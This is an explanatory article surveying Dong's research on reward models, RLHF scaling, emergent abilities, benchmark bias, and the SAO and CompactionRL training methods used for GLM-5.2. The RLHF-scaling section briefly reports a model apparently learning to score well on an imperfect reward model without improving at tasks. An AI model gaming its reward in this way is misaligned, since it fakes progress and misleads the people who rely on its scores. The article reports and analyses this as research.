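LongAlign trains a model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences instead. People compare outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

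Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built a reward model for generated images. Annotators ranked four to nine images made from the same prompt, considering how well each matched the prompt, how realistic it was and whether it was harmful. A ranking of four images gives up to six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives up to 36. In total, 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 pairs. For each pair, the training minimises

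loss = −log σ(f(T, x) − f(T, y))

where T is the prompt, x is the image people preferred, y is the other image and f is the model's score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability that people prefer x. If x scores 2 and y scores 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes harder to correct them. Only differences matter, so annotators never have to agree on what a score of 2 means.

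ImageReward picked the image people preferred in 65.1% of test pairs, against 54.8% for CLIP, a common measure of how well an image matches a text. That may be close to the limit, because annotators agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. Xu and colleagues also used the score to train image generators that start from random noise and remove it in 40 steps. Scores became informative after about 30 steps, so the method stops at a random point in the last ten, predicts the finished image and adjusts the generator to raise the predicted image's score.

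Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, trained a model to answer 61 yes-or-no questions about an image, or 64 about a video. Each question has a weight, set by fitting a simple statistical model to people's choices, and the final score is the sum of the weights of the questions answered "yes". Anyone can therefore see what contributed to a score, whereas a single number would not explain why one image beat another. On the team's own video test, VisionReward matched people's preferences 72.1% of the time, excluding cases where they had no preference, against 62.5% for the best rival. On two test sets created by others, it came slightly behind the best specialised models, with 81.7% against 83.5% on one of them.

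### Diminishing returns in RLHF

Pre-training improves fairly predictably with more computing power. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models, with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters, to test whether RLHF does too. They found that RLHF improved much less.

During training, the model generates several answers to each prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. Most of the benefit came from going from one answer to four. Going from eight to 16 added little, and on AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language chat, 16 answers made the results worse. The gains with four answers were modest, with the average over five tests of reasoning and knowledge rising from 50.7 to 52.3. A larger reward model helped somewhat. Larger main models gained less than smaller ones when the reward model stayed the same size.

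Training on more prompts also helped little after the early stages, even though the rewards kept rising. This suggests that the model was learning to score well on an imperfect reward model without getting better at the tasks. But using the same reward model to pick the best of several answers improved results much more than training on its scores did, so the training method also left some of the reward model's information unused. Hou and colleagues recommend four or eight answers per prompt, a large and varied dataset for the reward model, and a moderate number of good prompts for the main model.

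*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also found that more prompts are not always better. Performance fell when the researchers raised the share of newly collected data they used from 10% to 20% or 50%. They concluded that good prompts are scarce.

### Emergent abilities and pre-training loss

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Dong's view of scale changed because of *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which defined emergence by pre-training loss instead. The team trained three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. On four of the 12 datasets (MMLU, C-Eval,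 GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores began to improve only once the loss fell below about 2.2. On the other eight, scores rose steadily as the loss fell.

Rylan Schaeffer and others had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which makes steady improvement look sudden. If an answer needs ten correct steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 50% to 90% raises the chance of a perfect answer from 0.1% to 35%.

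Du and colleagues replied by rescoring two of the four datasets, MMLU and C-Eval, with measures that give partial credit. The probability that the model assigned to the right option still began to rise only near the threshold. The Brier score, which measures the error across all four options, improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than the 0.75 that a model would get by giving every option a probability of 25%. This is a good reply for multiple-choice exams, but it is less convincing for mathematics problems, where a correct answer takes several steps and the objection is strongest.

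The value of 2.2 is not universal either, because loss depends on the training text and how the model splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models may not bring further jumps.

### Testing their own models

The scores in AgentBench and LongBench v2 show little sign of favoring GLM models, although a group that builds models has an incentive to write tests that suit them. ChatGLM-6B scored 0.11 on AgentBench, second from last. Six of that paper's 22 authors came from Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley. LongBench v2 used two GLM models to filter out easy questions, which probably lowered GLM scores, if it affected them at all.

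Training towards a test is a greater risk. AgentTuning's records came from the same kinds of task as those in AgentBench. Zeng and colleagues looked for leaked test questions and found none, but training on similar tasks still makes high AgentBench scores less informative. On LongBench-Chat, GLM-4 scored 87.3, against 87.2 for GPT-4 Turbo and 87.7 for Claude 3 Opus. One paper had introduced both LongBench-Chat and the method that prepared GLM-4 for long texts, so the near-tie is weak evidence that the models were equally good.

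*MiniLongBench* offers a version of LongBench that takes less compute to run, and *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses LongBench v2 to test a memory method. *Exploring Autonomous Agents through the Lens of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes AgentBench's environments. These papers show that the tests are useful to others, but only independent comparisons of GLM with its rivals could show whether the tests favour GLM. LongBench v2 was still in use in January 2026, but the scores above date from 2023 and 2024 and are weak evidence about today's models or the current gap between open and commercial ones.

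### Dong's place among the authors

| Paper | Dong's place | Last author |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, *AgentBench* | 21st of 22 | Tang |
| Zeng and colleagues, *AgentTuning* | Sixth of seven | Tang |
| *LongBench* | 11th of 13 | Juanzi Li |
| Bai and colleagues, *LongAlign* | Eighth of nine | Juanzi Li |
| Bai and colleagues, *LongBench v2* | Tenth of 12 | Juanzi Li |
| Du and colleagues, on emergent abilities | Third of four, joint corresponding author | Tang |
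| Xu and colleagues, *ImageReward* | Last of eight, joint corresponding author | Dong |
| Hou and colleagues, *Does RLHF Scale?* | Last of ten | Dong |
| Xu and colleagues, *VisionReward* | Last of 22, sole corresponding author | Dong |

The last author in this field is usually the senior researcher who supervised the work, so Dong's claim to credit is strongest for human feedback. Hou and Jiazheng Xu, the first author of both image papers, are his doctoral students. The names of two of AgentTuning's three joint first authors, Mingdao Liu and Rui Lu, also appear on his student list.

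Dong's part in the long-context work looks smaller. LongBench v2's contribution list credits him, Tang, Li and Lei Hou with supervision and fundraising, and others with designing the test, running the evaluation and writing the paper. His page does not include LongBench or LongAlign among his selected recent works.

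## Reinforcement learning for long tasks and its use in GLM-5.2

The diminishing returns from RLHF came partly from its imperfect reward model. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the result in place of a reward model. Much of Dong's later work applies reinforcement learning to such problems and to agents. T1 and TreeRL, both from 2025, train models to reason, and SWE-Dev trains them to fix software. WebRL trains agents to use websites, MobileRL to operate phones, DeepDive to search for information, and AgentRL to handle several kinds of task. Dong is the last author of T1, TreeRL, SWE-Dev and MobileRL. TreeRL's second author is Ziniu Hu, who was Dong's intern at Microsoft in 2019.

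Two papers from July 2026 present methods for tasks that take an agent many steps. One method changes how training uses each attempt, and the other lets an attempt continue after the context window fills up. GLM-5.2's training used both, according to the papers. Dong is the last author of both papers, after Tang. Zhenyu Hou, the first author of GraphMAE, and Yujiang Li share first authorship of both and did the work as interns at Zhipu.

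### Training on single attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, has a model attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. GRPO rescales these differences, then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

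The attempts in a group can't be compared until the slowest one finishes. Some coding attempts end quickly, while others take hundreds of turns. Asynchronous training keeps the processors busy by updating the model while attempts are still running, but a finished attempt has to wait for the rest of its group. Meanwhile the model changes, so it learns from the behaviour of an outdated version of itself.

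In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model make one attempt per task and train on it as soon as it ends. Their method, SAO, replaces GRPO's group average with a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from any point in an attempt. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after the model writes a command, the command gets credit for the increase. SAO can therefore reward a good plan and penalise a later mistake in the same attempt, whereas GRPO gives every token the same credit. SAO excludes text returned by tools from the calculation because the model did not write it.

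A poor value model would assign credit almost at random. Hou and colleagues therefore first train it on a large amount of data, then update it twice for every update of the main model. They also freeze its attention layers, which had made training unstable. The value model starts as a copy of the main model, so it roughly doubles the memory needed for training.

### The masking rule

Even a single attempt can be out of date by the time the training uses it, and several versions of the model may have written parts of it. For each token, SAO compares the current model's probability with the one recorded when the token was written:

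r = π_now(token | text so far) / π_then(token | text so far)

It multiplies the token's credit by

f(r) = r if 1 − ε_low < r < 1 + ε_high, and 0 otherwise

In the mathematics experiments, ε_low was 0.3 and ε_high was 5.0, so the limits on the ratio were 0.7 and 6.0. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.20 to 0.10, its ratio is 0.5 and SAO drops it. If the probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.30, the ratio is 1.5 and SAO keeps it. In the coding experiments, the limits were 0.2 and 4.0, so SAO would keep the token in both cases.

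PPO, the older standard method, ignores a token only if its probability has already moved too far in the direction training is pushing it. If the token with a ratio of 0.5 had earned positive credit, PPO would still use it to raise the probability again. SAO drops the token regardless of credit. SAO also needs only the recorded probabilities, while earlier asynchronous methods needed an old copy of the model too. Hou and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for this simplicity.

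### Results on a Qwen model

The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. For mathematics, the team first fine-tuned the model to combine reasoning with Python code. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and BeyondAIME is a harder set of problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, with tests that check whether the agent has fixed each one.

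| Model | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned (mathematics without Python) | 85.0 | 63.0 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuned to use Python | 80.4 | 53.3 | Not used |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | Not reported |
| GRPO with SAO's masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 29.8 |

The untuned model scored only 14.6 on AIME with Python, probably because it had not learned to use Python well. Its score without tools, 85.0, is a fairer baseline. SAO and Python together raised that score by about 12 points.

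The masking rule made more difference than the switch to single attempts, accounting for 9.3 of the 13.1 points between ordinary GRPO and SAO on AIME. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores were measured before that, while SAO trained stably for about a thousand steps. When GRPO used the same masking, SAO led by about four points on each of four mathematics tests, which is unlikely to be chance. Its lead of 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence, because it amounts to 14 problems and Hou and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between runs.

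They also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One value-model update per step instead of two | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of recent rewards instead of a value model | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Freezing the attention layers helped a lot on AIME but hardly at all on BeyondAIME. When an average of each problem's last eight rewards replaced the value model, the language model did about as well as it had before reinforcement learning. Giving credit to whole turns instead of individual tokens also lowered the scores. After 400 steps, the better of two turn-level versions scored 87.3 on AIME, compared with 89.8 for the token-level method.

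### Online learning and misuse

A system that learns from its users usually has only one response to each request, so GRPO has no other responses to compare it with. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed from cute to *chuunibyou* (the grandiose manner of a self-important teenager) and then to classical. GLM-4.7 judged the style and quality of each text. SAO adapted quickly after each change, while a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards adapted more slowly.

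The paper warns that learning from real users would need stronger safeguards, monitoring and a privacy review. It also warns that cheaper and more stable training could make it easier to optimise models for harmful goals if developers do not filter data, control access and evaluate the results. The method would presumably adapt to a harmful preference as quickly as it did to those in the experiment, but the experiment did not test harmful goals, and all its preferences came from a controlled simulation.

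### An outside test of SAO

The value model behind SAO is not public, so in *Li2SAO*, a paper from the Chinese retailer JD.com, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method without the preliminary training of the value model. They called this version LiSAO and compared it with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scores below were measured after 500 training steps and averaged over three years of AIME.

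| Method | Mathematics without tools | Mathematics with Python |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 67.0 | 64.6 |

LiSAO was ahead of GRPO with tools but behind it without them. Bai and colleagues suggest that a value model helps more when an attempt includes several tool calls, because it can distinguish useful calls from mistaken ones. Early on, at step 100, LiSAO had trailed by 9.9 points without tools and 6.0 with them, because its value model was still making poor predictions.

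Li²SAO, their own method, begins with groups of eight attempts and trains the value model to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Once the model's predictions are good enough, the method switches permanently to single attempts, which happened around step 140 in these runs. The attempts used for training then became much less out of date, which supports Hou and colleagues' explanation of why groups cause problems.

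Single attempts also saved time. With eight processors split evenly between generating attempts and training, GRPO took 51.5 hours without tools and LiSAO took 31.8. Part of that gap came from the even split, since GRPO took 36.4 hours when six of the processors generated attempts. With two larger models, LiSAO beat GRPO on SWE-bench Verified by only 0.8 and 0.4 points.

These results support the claim that single attempts make training faster, but they show only a small accuracy advantage on agent tasks. They do not test the full method, because Hou and colleagues consider the value model's preliminary training essential. GRPO also trained for all 500 steps without collapsing, so the collapse in the SAO experiments probably depended on the model and settings as well as on GRPO.

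Other researchers are trying to avoid the overhead of a separate value model. *SAPO* (2026) uses one network both to act and to predict rewards, and *SPO++* (2026) uses no value model.

### Training agents to summarise their work

SAO does not help when an attempt outgrows the context window. Many coding agents then summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary, but developers usually add this step after training. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes this step part of training.

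When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the model writes a summary of the task, the files it has changed, the errors it has encountered and what it still has to do. It then continues with its original instructions, the summary and its last two turns. It can do this up to three times per attempt. If the attempt succeeds, the training rewards the summaries as well as the actions. Li and colleagues do not score the summaries separately, because it is hard to predict which details will matter.

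Better summaries improve the agent's results. Running on GLM-4.7-Flash, the agent solved 50.5% of a set of software problems when it wrote its own summaries and 55.5% when a stronger Qwen model wrote them.

Summaries divide an attempt into segments of very different lengths. If every segment had equal weight, a short summary would count as much as a long stretch of work, and attempts with more summaries would count more. The method therefore weights every token equally, whereas LongAlign weighted every example equally.

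Training also has to account for how far each token is from the final result. Tokens further from the end should usually get less credit, but if each segment is treated separately, the reward appears to arrive at the end of every one. Li and colleagues correct this by multiplying the credit in earlier segments by

(γλ)^N

where N is the number of trained tokens in later segments, and γ and λ control how quickly credit fades with distance. They set γ to 1 and λ to 1 − 1/(1.5 × length), so for a response of 1,000 tokens λ is 1 − 1/1500. If 3,000 trained tokens follow, the factor is about 0.135, and a token that would have had a credit of 1 gets 0.135. This is an approximation. An exact calculation would have to work backwards through the segments, which would prevent the system from processing them in parallel.

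### CompactionRL's results

Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, and GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion. They tested both on 200 SWE-bench Verified problems and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Every model in the table could use summaries during the tests.

| Reinforcement learning | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench |
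|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 21.3 | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| Without summaries | 62.5 | 23.6 | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| With summaries, but no reward for writing them | 64.5 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 | 56.0 | 20.2 |

CompactionRL raised GLM-4.5-Air's SWE-bench score by 6.6 points, or about 13 of the 200 problems, and GLM-4.7-Flash's by 5.5 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning made GLM-4.7-Flash worse at working from summaries. Rewarding the summaries added less than two points on SWE-bench but 4.5 and 7.8 points on Terminal-Bench. GLM-4.5-Air's SWE-bench score fell to 60.0 without the method's equal weighting of tokens and to 63.0 without its correction for distance.

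The summaries became longer and more detailed during training. In one comparison, a model that had not been trained to summarise recorded an old database error as if it were current. It then kept trying to fix a problem it had already solved, and failed. The overall improvement was modest: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rated the summaries from CompactionRL at 3.52 out of 5 on average, against 3.30 for those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

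A larger context window is an alternative to summaries. GLM-4.5-Air scored 64.0 on SWE-bench when trained with a 160,000-token window and no summaries, slightly below the 66.4 that CompactionRL reached with 80,000 tokens at a time. But the CompactionRL model scored 61.8 when it worked in one 160,000-token window without summaries, so the training helps most when the agent can keep using summaries.

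### GLM-5.2 and its successors

Neither paper measures the effect of its method on GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters. SAO's experiments use a much smaller Qwen model, and CompactionRL's use two smaller GLM models. A direct test would require training GLM-5.2 with and without each method, which would be very expensive.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights four days later, according to Lambert (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. The model scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 63.5 for GLM-5.1, according to Zhipu figures reported in 凤凰网科技's *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026). *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* ranks it first among open models and third overall on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with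 cost-effective coding model*, calls it the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark.

The new training methods may have contributed to these results, but Zhipu also changed the model's architecture and emphasised its million-token context window. A window that large fills up less often than the 64,000- and 80,000-token windows in the CompactionRL experiments, so summaries may matter less, though they could still be useful on the largest projects. 凤凰网科技 reported that GLM-5.2 used 880,000 tokens in one demonstration to build an application for the web and phones.

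Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by late August, when gen-ai.news reported on GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that can also process images (*Z.ai Releases GLM-5.3-Flash*, 2026). SemiAnalysis lists SAO with summaries among the notable techniques of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

In September 2026, Zhipu set out a plan to train models in environments built by earlier models. The July papers came out before the plan, so they cannot show whether Dong was involved in it.

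According to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), GLM-5.4 reached subscribers on 23 November. It became available through Mistral, a French AI company, on 2 December. Its main technical change is in the architecture. Faisal explains in *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision* (2026) that Zhipu continued training the GLM-5 base model but made it run 28 of its layers twice, which allows more computation per token without adding parameters.
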